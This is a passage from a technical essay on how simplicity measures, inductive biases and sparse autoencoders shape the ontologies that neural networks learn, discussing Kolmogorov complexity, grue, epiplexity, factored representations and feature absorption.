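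The constant c doesn't depend on x, but it can be large. If c is 100,000 bits and the shortest description of some data takes a billion bits, changing the language changes the total by at most 0.01%. For a data set of 10,000 bits, the theorem gives no useful limit. We can even design a language to favour one data set. In this language, the one-bit program "0" prints that data set, and every other program has a "1" added to the front. The chosen data set then has a complexity of one bit, while the complexity of every other data set rises by only one bit.

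More data doesn't always solve this problem. The theorem limits how much the total length of the shortest description can change between languages, but a choice between ontologies depends on the difference between two totals. Suppose two hypotheses make identical predictions about everything a learner will ever observe. Then L(D|H) is the same for both, and only L(H) separates them. If their lengths differ by 200 bits in one language and c is 100,000 bits, another language can reverse the order.

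### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar argument without any programs. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

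"Grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a time. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed excluding predicates whose definitions refer to particular times or places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why this doesn't solve the problem. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "grue" needs no definition, but the definition of "green" mentions a time, because an object is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. The disc example has the same symmetry, because the same formulas convert size and brightness into u₁ and u₂ and convert u₁ and u₂ back.

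Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions than "grue". This describes how people choose words, but a network with random initial weights has made no predictions, so its architecture and training procedure have to supply the preference for "green" over "grue".

Another reply uses the invariance theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some measures of simplicity become independent of language as the amount of data grows, which partly answers the charge that they are arbitrary. A learner that starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs at most c extra bits to express "green", and after t a single green emerald refutes the grue hypothesis. This limits the long-run harm of a bad vocabulary, but before t the two hypotheses fit equally well and their ranking depends on the language. Later versions of MDL don't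 help here either, because if each hypothesis is a family with only one member, both families have the same complexity and the hypotheses tie.

The preference for "green" over "grue" comes from the starting vocabulary. A defender of simplicity who replies that nobody would seriously start with "grue" is right about people, but concedes this point. For a learned world model, the vocabulary depends on what the network can express with few units. Many networks consist of units that output 0 for negative inputs and copy positive ones. Ten such units can produce the ten straight pieces exactly, but no finite number of them can produce x² exactly.

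### Limits on computing time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that a learner with limited computing power can find different structure in the same data. They restrict the two-part code to the set 𝒫_T of programs that finish within a time limit T. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives the formula as

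MDL_T(D) = min { ℓ(P) + E[−log₂ P(D)] }, for P in 𝒫_T

where ℓ(P) is the program's length and E is the average over possible data. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity. It measures how much structure a learner with that time limit can extract.

A pseudorandom generator shows how far this measure can differ from Kolmogorov complexity. It turns a short secret key into a long sequence that cryptographers believe no reasonably fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. A million bits of its output have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the generator and the key form a short program. But a learner with limited time and no key can do no better than treat the bits as coin tosses, so its best program is tiny and nearly all of the million bits count as noise.

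Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. This rule produces patterns such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To predict where a glider in empty space will be after 4,000 steps, a program can apply the rule to the grid 4,000 times or add 1,000 to each of the glider's coordinates. The cells and their rule give the shortest complete description, but a model with gliders in its ontology gets the answer much faster. Finzi and colleagues point out that a learner with unlimited computing power could simulate the cells, while a limited one would learn the types of objects and how they behave. The limited learner's model can therefore contain more structure than the rule that produced its data.

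On this view, the simplest suitable ontology depends on the learner's computing budget as well as its tasks. That makes the measure more realistic but harder to optimize in training. *Compositional Objectives* notes that existing ways to estimate epiplexity don't provide the low-compute signal that gradient-based training needs at each step.

### Four numbers for an orbit

Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of a planet orbiting a known mass each need four numbers, so we can't choose between them by counting variables. The counts match because a smooth change of variables that loses no information never changes the number of variables.

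Other measures do separate them. Kepler's description has fewer variables that change over time. It also takes less computation to predict an undisturbed planet's position far ahead, because we can skip the positions in between. But Newton's description has the shorter rule for a single time step.

Newton's description has the greater reach, as the example of the passing star showed. If the star has mass M₃ and position **r**₃, and the sun stays fixed, we add one term to the planet's acceleration:

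GM₃ (**r**₃ − **r**) / |**r**₃ − **r**|³

We also need the star's mass, position and velocity, which adds five numbers for motion in a plane. The planet's variables keep their meaning, and the new term has the same form as the old one. Astronomers can also keep the drifting ellipse, but the equations for its drift take the disturbing force as an input, so this version needs both forces and ellipses.

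Reach is part of what makes an ontology suitable. Ellipses alone, however simple, are inadequate if the tasks include disturbed orbits, and Newton's advantage matters only in that case.

A theory may need a larger ontology to explain more. Philosophers distinguish parsimony about what exists from elegance, the simplicity of a theory's principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the discovery of Neptune to show how the two can conflict. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbits of other planets by proposing a planet that nobody had yet observed, which added an object but left the laws of motion unchanged. Minimising only the number of objects would have ruled Neptune out. Under a two-part code, adding Neptune shortens the total description if specifying the planet takes fewer bits than recording the irregularities it explains.

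### Quantum and post-quantum representations

The most compact ontology may also be an unfamiliar one. A hidden Markov model explains a sequence by assuming that its source is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. An observer who doesn't know which one it is in can assign a probability to each. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on sequences that no such model can generate, even though predicting them requires tracking only a few numbers.

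One of their sources, the Bloch Walk, emits the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. An optimal predictor needs two numbers, x and z, which both start at 0. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues used, the probabilities of the next symbol are

P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069z and P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069z

P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069x and P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069x

After a 0, z rises to 0.27, so another 0 becomes slightly more likely than a 1. If the next symbol is a 2, x rises to 0.27 and z falls to −0.26, so a 1 is now more likely than a 0. These rules describe repeated measurements of a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, where measuring one property disturbs another. A classical description needs infinitely many hidden states, but the quantum description needs only a point on a disc. Riechers and colleagues call another source, the Moon process, post-quantum. It has a three-dimensional description, but no finite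 classical or quantum system can generate it.

They trained small transformers and three kinds of recurrent network to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from the activations to the optimal predictor's state. To check the result, they compared the similarities between pairs of states in the network with those in the theory. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for transformers and LSTMs. With a classical approximation based on the last three symbols, it was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Untrained networks also matched the theory poorly.

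The networks ran on ordinary computers, so "quantum" refers only to the form of the representation. They store the quantum state as ordinary real numbers, and the number of neurons this takes grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Riechers and colleagues estimate that imitating a 4,000-qubit circuit would take about 2⁴⁰⁰¹ neurons, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The high scores on the Bloch Walk are weaker evidence for a hidden quantum state than they appear. The formulas above give z = (P(0) − P(1))/0.138, so a linear map can recover the state from the next-symbol probabilities, which any accurate network must compute. A third source is a stronger test because it has only two symbols, so the next-symbol probabilities contain one independent number, while the optimal predictor's state has three. The networks represented that state well too. All the networks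 used contexts of at most eight symbols, and the Bloch Walk has 87,380 such contexts, so a table with one entry per context could have made the same predictions. The claim that no finite classical model exists applies to exact prediction of sequences of any length.

Even with these limits, the experiments show that small networks can learn a compact state that isn't a set of probabilities over a finite list of hidden conditions. Using hidden conditions instead would require either an approximation or infinitely many of them. The most compact state is unique only up to a linear transformation, so compactness determines the number of coordinates but not the choice of axes.

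## Whether neural networks prefer simple functions and separate parts

A measure of simplicity affects a network's ontology only if training tends to find solutions that are simple by that measure. Most loss functions contain no term for description length or the number of variables, so the tendency has to come from the architecture and the training procedure. Researchers have looked for tendencies toward simple input-output functions and toward representations with separate parts, and a network could have either tendency without the other.

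### Random weights and simple functions

We can measure an architecture's bias before any training by giving a network random weights and recording which function it computes. Many repetitions give P(f), the probability that random weights produce the function f. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this for networks of ReLUs, the units that output 0 for negative inputs and copy positive ones. They found that

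P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) estimates the function's description length by compressing a list of its outputs. Complex functions were exponentially less likely than simple ones. But nobody could turn this bias up or down much, so it remained possible that some other property made trained networks generalize well.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions. They used networks of tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, because the bias weakens in these networks as the spread σ of the random initial weights increases. Each function to be learned gave a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 possible settings of seven bits. The networks trained on 64 of the answers and predicted the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training answers perfectly,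 and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest. Networks with σ = 1 predicted simple functions much better than networks with σ = 8, but both did badly on very complex functions.

The networks with σ = 8 were still strongly biased toward simple functions, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But this bias wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−K/2), the total probability at K = 100 is about 34 million (2²⁵) times that at K = 50, so the learner finds complex functions almost every time.

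To predict what trained networks would learn, Mingard and colleagues also combined the bias of random networks with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends, so training seems to add little to the initial bias in this small system. Networks that classified photographs and handwritten digits also generalized worse with a larger σ. Mingard and colleagues expect biases from the training procedure to matter too in large models.

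This kind of simplicity bias does not directly choose an ontology. K(f) depends only on the network's answers, so it is the same for two networks that compute the same function, even if one represents a disc's size and brightness separately and the other represents mixtures of them. The bias can help choose between functions that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

### Learning the activation function

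The activation function is the rule that turns a unit's combined input into its output, such as ReLU or tanh. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a learning procedure to design this rule, which they represented as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights with the rule fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the rule to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by adding up all the rises and falls in its output as the input moves in a straight line from one training example to another. An output that rises from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back five times scores 10.

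For image classification, ReLU was already close to the best choice. The procedure turned it into a function very similar to GeLU, a popular smooth variant, and accuracy hardly changed. Learned activation functions helped more on tables of data, where a small change in an input such as the day of the week can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the trees. The best level of complexity varied from one data set to another.

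The most informative comparison used the same images for two tasks, choosing among ten digit labels and outputting the digit's value as a number. Learned activation functions helped much more on the numerical task, and the better networks computed more complex functions. So the useful amount of simplicity bias can depend on the form of the output, even when the images and correct answers stay the same. On photographs of house numbers, networks with different activation functions had different accuracies at the same measured complexity. Teney and colleagues conclude that complexity captures only part of an inductive bias.

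### Shortcuts

Suppose a robot has to learn which doors are locked, and every locked door in its training images is red. Colour is easier to detect than the position of a bolt, and a network that uses colour makes no mistakes until it encounters a locked blue door. The simplest ontology for the training data has a variable for colour and none for the bolt.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues reported in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that networks can rely entirely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones. Mingard and colleagues accept that too strong a simplicity bias makes complex functions hard to find. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. One of its methods uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts, because if such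 a network can solve a supposedly hard problem, the data probably contain a superficial clue.

Teney and colleagues found that different activation functions could lead a network to use different features of the same images. This gives designers some control over whether the network uses the shortcut, but they still need a way to tell which feature they want, such as validation data in which the shortcut fails.

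Shortcuts are a stronger objection to narrow training data than to simplicity itself. If the data included enough locked blue doors, the colour rule would need a long list of exceptions, and representing the bolt would give a shorter total description. But training data rarely cover every situation a system will face, so a bias toward simplicity can remove variables the system will need later. Training on more varied tasks should reduce this danger.

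### Degree and realization degree

Zhang and colleagues asked whether many tasks and a bias toward simplicity could together determine the latent variables. They treat the observations and the latent variables as strings of bits with values +1 and −1, because computers store all numbers as bits. Any function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different bits. For example, the function that outputs 1 when two bits are both 1, and −1 otherwise, is

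(x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − 1)/2

The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest product that has a nonzero weight, which is 2 here. If a function has several outputs, its degree is the sum of their degrees.

Degree depends only on the function, so two ways of computing the same function have the same degree. To compare them, Zhang and colleagues define the realization degree as the sum of the degrees of all the steps in the computation. If a network first computes a representation Φ and then applies g to it, the realization degree is deg(Φ) + deg(g). In their analysis, a network with a low-degree bias minimises this sum.

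For example, suppose an observation has ten bits and there are ten latent variables, where z₁ is the product of all ten bits and z₂ to z₁₀ equal x₂ to x₁₀. Computing all the latent variables has degree 10 + 9 = 19. If the only task is to output z₁ + z₂, a direct solution has degree 10, while a solution that first computes all the latent variables has degree 19 + 1 = 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any single task, the best direct solution has a degree no higher than one that goes through a representation, which may contain variables the task doesn't need.

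Several tasks can use the same representation, so its degree counts only once. Suppose the network must output z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃ and z₁ + z₄. Three direct solutions have a total degree of 30, but the solution with a shared representation has a total degree of 19 + 3 = 22. In general, with d latent variables, sharing gives a lower total degree if it reduces the degrees of the individual tasks by more than d² in total. This condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. In the example, sharing reduces each task's degree by 9, so the theorem guarantees an advantage only for 12 or more tasks, although three are already enough.

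### Which representation many tasks select

Sharing gives a reason to have some representation, but it doesn't determine which one. Consider two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, and a rival pair, v₁ = z₁ and v₂ = z₁z₂, which contains the same information because z₂ = v₁v₂. Outputting z₂ has degree 1 in the first pair and degree 2 in the second. For outputting z₁z₂, the degrees are reversed.

If all tasks are equally likely, these differences cancel. Two bits have 16 yes-or-no functions, and their average degree is 1.5 whichever pair we use. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version, which they compare to the no-free-lunch theorem. As the number of uniformly random tasks grows, all representations that keep the necessary information approach the same average complexity per task. The complexity of computing the representation adds less and less to this average because the network computes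 it only once.

A small preference for simple tasks breaks the tie. In Zhang and colleagues' main theorem, each task is drawn in two stages. First, a maximum degree k is drawn from 1 to d, where every value has nonzero probability. Then a task is drawn at random from those whose degree in the true latent variables is at most k.

In the two-variable example, six yes-or-no functions have degree at most 1: two constants, z₁, −z₁, z₂ and −z₂. Their average degree is 4/6 in the true variables but 1 in the rival pair, where z₂ and −z₂ have degree 2. If only 1% of tasks come from this group, the true variables lower the average degree per task by about 0.0033. Over enough tasks, the total reduction outweighs any fixed difference in how hard the two representations are to compute. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the number of tasks goes to infinity, the representation with the lowest realization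 degree contains the true variables, apart from their order and signs.

This proof allows the latent variables to be statistically dependent, whereas the proofs for independent component analysis require them to be independent. Every combination of their values must be possible, but some can be much more common than others. Children's height and reading ability could therefore remain separate variables even though both increase with age.

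### What the theorem needs

The theorem assumes that the low-degree tasks are simple in the true variables. If they were simple in v₁ and v₂ instead, the same proof would select v₁ and v₂. The theorem therefore identifies the variables in which the system's tasks are unusually easy to express. These may be the variables that generated the data, but the observations don't guarantee that.

The sampled tasks must also include some of degree 1, such as outputting z₁ itself. This resembles giving the network labels for its latent variables. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tasks can be exponentially rare when there are many variables, and suspect that the requirement is often unnecessary.

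The other conditions are further from practice. The number of tasks must go to infinity, and the learner must find the exact minimum of realization degree. Ordinary training lowers a loss on a finite data set, and a tendency toward simple functions is much weaker than exact minimisation. The architecture must also have a compatible basis, meaning that the building blocks it makes functions from must preserve their degrees. With an incompatible basis, the representation with the lowest realization degree can scramble the true variables in a complicated way. This is again the problem that a measure of simplicity depends on the language, which here is the architecture.

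Recovering the latent variables can improve predictions in unfamiliar situations. Zhang and colleagues consider training data in which only a few latent bits can be −1, followed by tests on all combinations. For some tasks that depend on the product of many latent variables, the lowest-degree direct solution does worse in the tests than always answering 0, which has a mean squared error of 1. A solution that uses the recovered variables has no error. The benefit is limited to tasks that the latent variables make much simpler. They can make other tasks harder, such as predicting the brightness of one pixel.

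### Polynomials and collisions

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea of a compatible basis by training networks to fit polynomials. Outside the training range, ReLU networks continue a curve such as x² with straight lines. They replaced half of the ReLUs in each layer with units that either copy their input or square it. The new networks continued quadratic and cubic curves much more accurately.

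They then made the same replacement in transformers that predicted how a thrown object moves and how two elastic objects collide. The original and modified transformers both had almost no training error, but the modified ones predicted more accurately for objects with speeds and sizes that were not in the training data.

A thrown object's height is a quadratic function of time, so a squaring unit supplies part of the answer, much as a context of two positions did for Newton's law. The experiments also measured prediction error, which doesn't show whether the networks recovered the latent variables. Still, the designers didn't specify when the networks should use the new units. Zhang and colleagues suggest offering a network several kinds of unit and relying on its simplicity bias to pick among them. This would require less knowledge of the right ontology than building it in, but the designers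 would still have to include suitable units.

### Five hidden processes

A network can compute a simple function using a representation that mixes separate parts together, so the preference for separate parts needs its own evidence. Some of the most precise evidence comes from networks trained on hidden Markov models. An observer's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. When there are three hidden states, any two of the probabilities determine the third, because all three add up to 1, so each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Belief-state geometry is the pattern of points that the observer can reach. Earlier experiments had found these patterns in the activations of trained transformers.

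Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, considered five three-state processes running at once. An observer that tracks all their states together needs a probability for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which takes 242 numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. Shai and colleagues call this the joint representation. If the processes are independent given the tokens seen so far, the probability of each combination is the product of five separate probabilities. The observer can then track each process with two numbers, or ten in total, which they call the factored representation.

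Three of the five processes had three hidden states and emitted one of three symbols. The other two were copies of the Bloch Walk, the process with a qubit-like state, which emitted one of four symbols. Each combination of five symbols had its own token, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The network had no information about which symbols a token stood for, so it had to learn the five processes from the order of the tokens.

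The researchers counted how many directions in the activations accounted for 95% of their variance. By this measure, the factored representation needs 10 directions and the joint one needs 135. The network used about 100 at the start of training and 11 at the end. Its activations had only 120 coordinates, too few for the full joint representation, but a network with 480 coordinates gave similar results. The researchers also varied one process at a time and measured how many dimensions each one used. The five counts added up to 14, and the processes together spanned 12 dimensions, so they occupied nearly separate parts of the activations. The same structure appeared in the token embeddings, before the network had combined any tokens.

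Factoring also worked when each process depended on the symbols of the processes before it, because an observer who sees all the symbols can still update its beliefs about each process separately.

### Factoring when it costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. If a token looks wrong for one process, an observer should suspect that it is noise and trust it less as evidence about the other four. This links the observer's beliefs about the five processes, so a representation that treats them separately loses information.

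At every level of noise, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near ten with 20% noise, but at higher levels they later expanded, and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs also showed a partial tendency to factor, though the number of dimensions was less clear in larger versions.

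The form of the loss function may explain part of this result. In the next-token formula, f(x)·g(y) has to match the logarithm of the token's probability, up to a constant. For independent processes, that logarithm is a sum:

log p(token) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄ + log p₅

where p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five symbols. The first three terms need at most two dimensions each and the last two need at most three each, or 12 altogether. A factored representation can supply this sum almost directly, while a joint one would need a further conversion. Shai and colleagues also note that, in their data, the next-symbol probabilities determine the state of each process. Their networks may therefore have factored mainly because the output formula made it convenient. Noise means that the logarithm no longer splits exactly, but it may still split well enough for the factored solution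 to be the easiest to find early in training.

### Processes that influence each other

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to pairs of simulated agents that each take the other's output as input. They proved that an observer who sees everything the agents exchange can keep separate beliefs about each agent if those beliefs start out independent. In a trained transformer, a linear probe recovered both sets of beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

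They also tested whether the network used these beliefs. They replaced the part of the activations that represented one agent with the values a different history would have produced. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. The method did not work for every process they tried, but where it did, it showed that the network used the information the probe had found.

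In another experiment, several agents passed messages round a circle, as in the game of telephone. A factored representation of N agents needs at most 8N dimensions (40 for five agents), while a joint one needs up to 9^N − 1 (59,048 for five). The practical difference is smaller, because the joint belief state hardly varies along most of its dimensions. At the 95% threshold, the joint belief state of five agents needs 124 dimensions, about 11 times as many as the factored one. With three to five agents, the transformers' representations were within one dimension of the factored prediction.

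Hiding some of the messages can remove this advantage. An observer who sees only one agent's outputs has to guess the other's, and this makes its beliefs about the two agents depend on each other. In one set of processes, hiding either agent's outputs raised the size of the ideal belief state from 8 dimensions to about 22. The transformers went from 16 dimensions on average to 27. This matters for realistic data because a camera or a text records only a small part of the interactions between things in the world.

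Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any two sequences can be described as the outputs of two agents that influence each other. Finding such a description is therefore not evidence that the world contains two agents. Dividing a process into parts is useful only if it makes the representation smaller, and the same process may have several useful divisions. It is an open question which of these a transformer would learn.

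### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that good performance brings good representations. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if it handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one way of adding for physics and another for calculus. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in an image generator also changes the leaves in the background. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept and no interference between concepts.

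Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network produces each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and occasionally added units. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers converted the skull network into ordinary layers, then used gradient descent to train a copy from new random weights to draw the same picture. The two networks' outputs were practically identical.

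Each unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so the researchers could see what every unit computed. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Nothing in the trained network was symmetric before the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

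The trained network might have contained the same parts as combinations of units, which looking at single units would miss. Kumar and colleagues also examined the main directions of variation in the activations and changed the weights in random directions. Again, only the bred skull varied in meaningful ways. They found similar differences for two other Picbreeder images, and trained networks made only of ReLUs were also disordered.

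The comparison is weaker evidence about training on broad data. The trained network had only one picture to reproduce, and any weights that gave the right pixels had the same loss. Given Zhang and colleagues' result for a single task, we would expect no shared representation in this case. The bred network's ancestors produced symmetric images long before they produced anything like a skull, and users continued the lines whose offspring interested them, which probably favoured networks that changed in meaningful ways. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced networks with many more units and connections. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

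### Evidence from language models

Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They call this clear evidence that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. Three trials of one pair of questions are too few for that conclusion, and a single mechanism for addition could also fail if the animals' names disrupted its input. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it may have a unified mechanism for arithmetic or merely separate mechanisms that cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

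Studies of a network's internal computations provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained on Othello moves. The board state could be read from its activations, but the network computed that state with many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbours were occupied. The rules of Othello are the same all over the board, so a unified representation would have used one rule for every square.

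*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two representations can give the same outputs on all the usual data and still make different predictions about what would happen if someone changed one part of the world. On this account, good test scores are weak evidence against fracture, and experimenters need to intervene.

### Small worlds and large models

Shai and colleagues present their findings as a reason for the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. But Shai and colleagues measured where a network stores its beliefs, while Kumar and colleagues examined how networks compute their outputs. A network could store its beliefs about five processes in five separate places and still update each one with a patchwork of special cases. The Othello network had a similar combination. So there is better evidence that networks learn cleanly separated variables than that they learn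 simple relations between them.

The synthetic experiments also favour factoring unusually strongly. The researchers built the data from separate processes and knew which parts to look for. In ordinary text, nobody knows the true parts or whether they are even approximately independent given the words. Shai and colleagues argue that large models are under extreme pressure to factor, because representing even a modest number of parts jointly would exceed their capacity. This is a good reason to expect some factoring, but a model could also save space by ignoring rare combinations or by using parts that people would not recognise.

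Kumar and colleagues propose an experiment that would help connect the two sets of results. One network would be trained to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and eventually far more, with an extra input that selects the skull. Symmetry might then become a shared part of the computation, because sharing it would take fewer resources than learning each skull's two halves separately. Or the network might accumulate more and more special cases while its loss continued to fall.

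## Sparse features and what they recover

Nobody knows in advance which parts to look for in a language model, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to identify candidates from its activations alone. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually call these items latents or features.

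SAEs are a fairly direct test of the commenter's idea that sparsity could lead to the right ontology. But they make the description of an already trained network sparse, whereas weight sparsity limits the connections inside the network.

### Superposition

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. The activations for an input are then a sum of the directions for the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 activations at each position in a text, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, but the model seems to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition is the use of more directions than dimensions, which requires the directions to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks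 and showed that a network can compute with concepts stored this way.

For example, a network can use superposition to represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The dot product of the activations with a direction gives a reading for that concept. If one concept is present with strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, leaving only the correct one. If two concepts are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which are weaker but still correct after the ReLU. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as when none are present. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

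It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because each neuron contributes to many concepts. An SAE tries to recover the directions themselves.

### Penalties on activity

Let x be the activations for one input. The SAE's encoder computes a list of strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), with one number for each dictionary item. The decoder multiplies each strength by its item's direction and adds the results. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D, the output is Df, usually plus a constant. The standard loss is

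‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the L1 norm, which is the sum of the strengths. A larger λ leaves fewer items active but makes the reconstruction worse.

Designers would prefer to penalize the L0 norm, the number of nonzero strengths. But a small change in a strength usually leaves that number unchanged, so the L0 norm gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The L1 norm does, but, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes, it also penalizes strength and so makes active items too weak. If an input contains one concept with strength m and the SAE assigns it strength f, the loss is (m − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = m − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any concept weaker than 0.1 disappears. Designers also fix the length of every direction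 in D at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its strengths and double the directions' lengths, which would lower the penalty without changing the output.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero. It has no penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage, but every input gets k items whether it is simple or complicated. JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a threshold for each item and penalize the L0 norm through an approximate gradient. In each case, the designer has to decide how much sparsity to impose.

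### A sparser dictionary that is wrong

Suppose a network represents two features, A and B, as perpendicular directions. A occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with B in 10%. B never occurs without A, and the other 60% of inputs contain neither. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it occurs.

The true dictionary has one item for A and one for B. Another two-item dictionary has one for A and one for the combination of A with B. Both can reconstruct every input perfectly.

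| Average per input | Items A and B | Items A and A-with-B |
|---|---|---|
| Active items (L0) | 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Total strength (L1) | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.44 |
| Squared error with at most one active item | 0.1 | 0 |
| Squared error with at most two active items | 0 | 0 |

Both penalties favour the rival dictionary, and so does a TopK SAE with k = 1. In the rival, the item that looks like A is active only when A occurs without B.

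The rival is simpler under some measures but not all. If we encode each item's state separately, the true dictionary takes 1.44 bits per input and the rival takes 1.35. If the code instead uses the rule "B never occurs without A", it needs to specify B's state only when A is present, and the true dictionary takes 1.30 bits. The rival also takes 1.30 bits if its code uses the fact that its two items never occur together. The two dictionaries therefore have the same description length once the code includes the relations between items. An SAE's penalty doesn't account for these relations, so the SAE lowers its loss by building the relation into the items.

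### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They trained a four-item SAE on artificial activations with four features. The SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the item for the broader feature stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present, as in the rival dictionary.

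They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. One SAE had an item that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.81. But it did not respond to the word "short", which had its own item. The "short" item's direction pointed toward "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the "starts with S" item's direction did, but the "short" item was about five times as strong when active, so it contributed about as much "starts with S" to the activations.

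The researchers then tested which items the model relied on to name the word's first letter. Removing the "short" item had by far the largest effect. After they took the "starts with S" component out of that item's direction, removing the item no longer had a significant effect. So the language model represented "short" as a word that starts with S, and only the SAE's dictionary made it an exception. The dictionary had the wrong partition, even though its "starts with S" item had a sensible label and looked right on most examples.

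Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. SAEs with few active features tended to miss cases, while those with many tended to produce false positives. Changing the size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

### The wrong amount of sparsity

An SAE can mix features even when they don't form a hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with too few active latents mixes features that tend to occur together, because this improves its reconstructions. With too many, it finds other solutions that also mix features.

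The two-feature example shows both problems. With one active item allowed (k = 1), only the rival dictionary has no error. With two (k = 2), the true dictionary also has no error, but the same holds for infinitely many others, so error no longer favors the rival but still can't single out the true dictionary. For example, one item could point along A − 0.5B and the other along B. Adding 0.5B to the first gives A, and adding 1.5B gives A with B.

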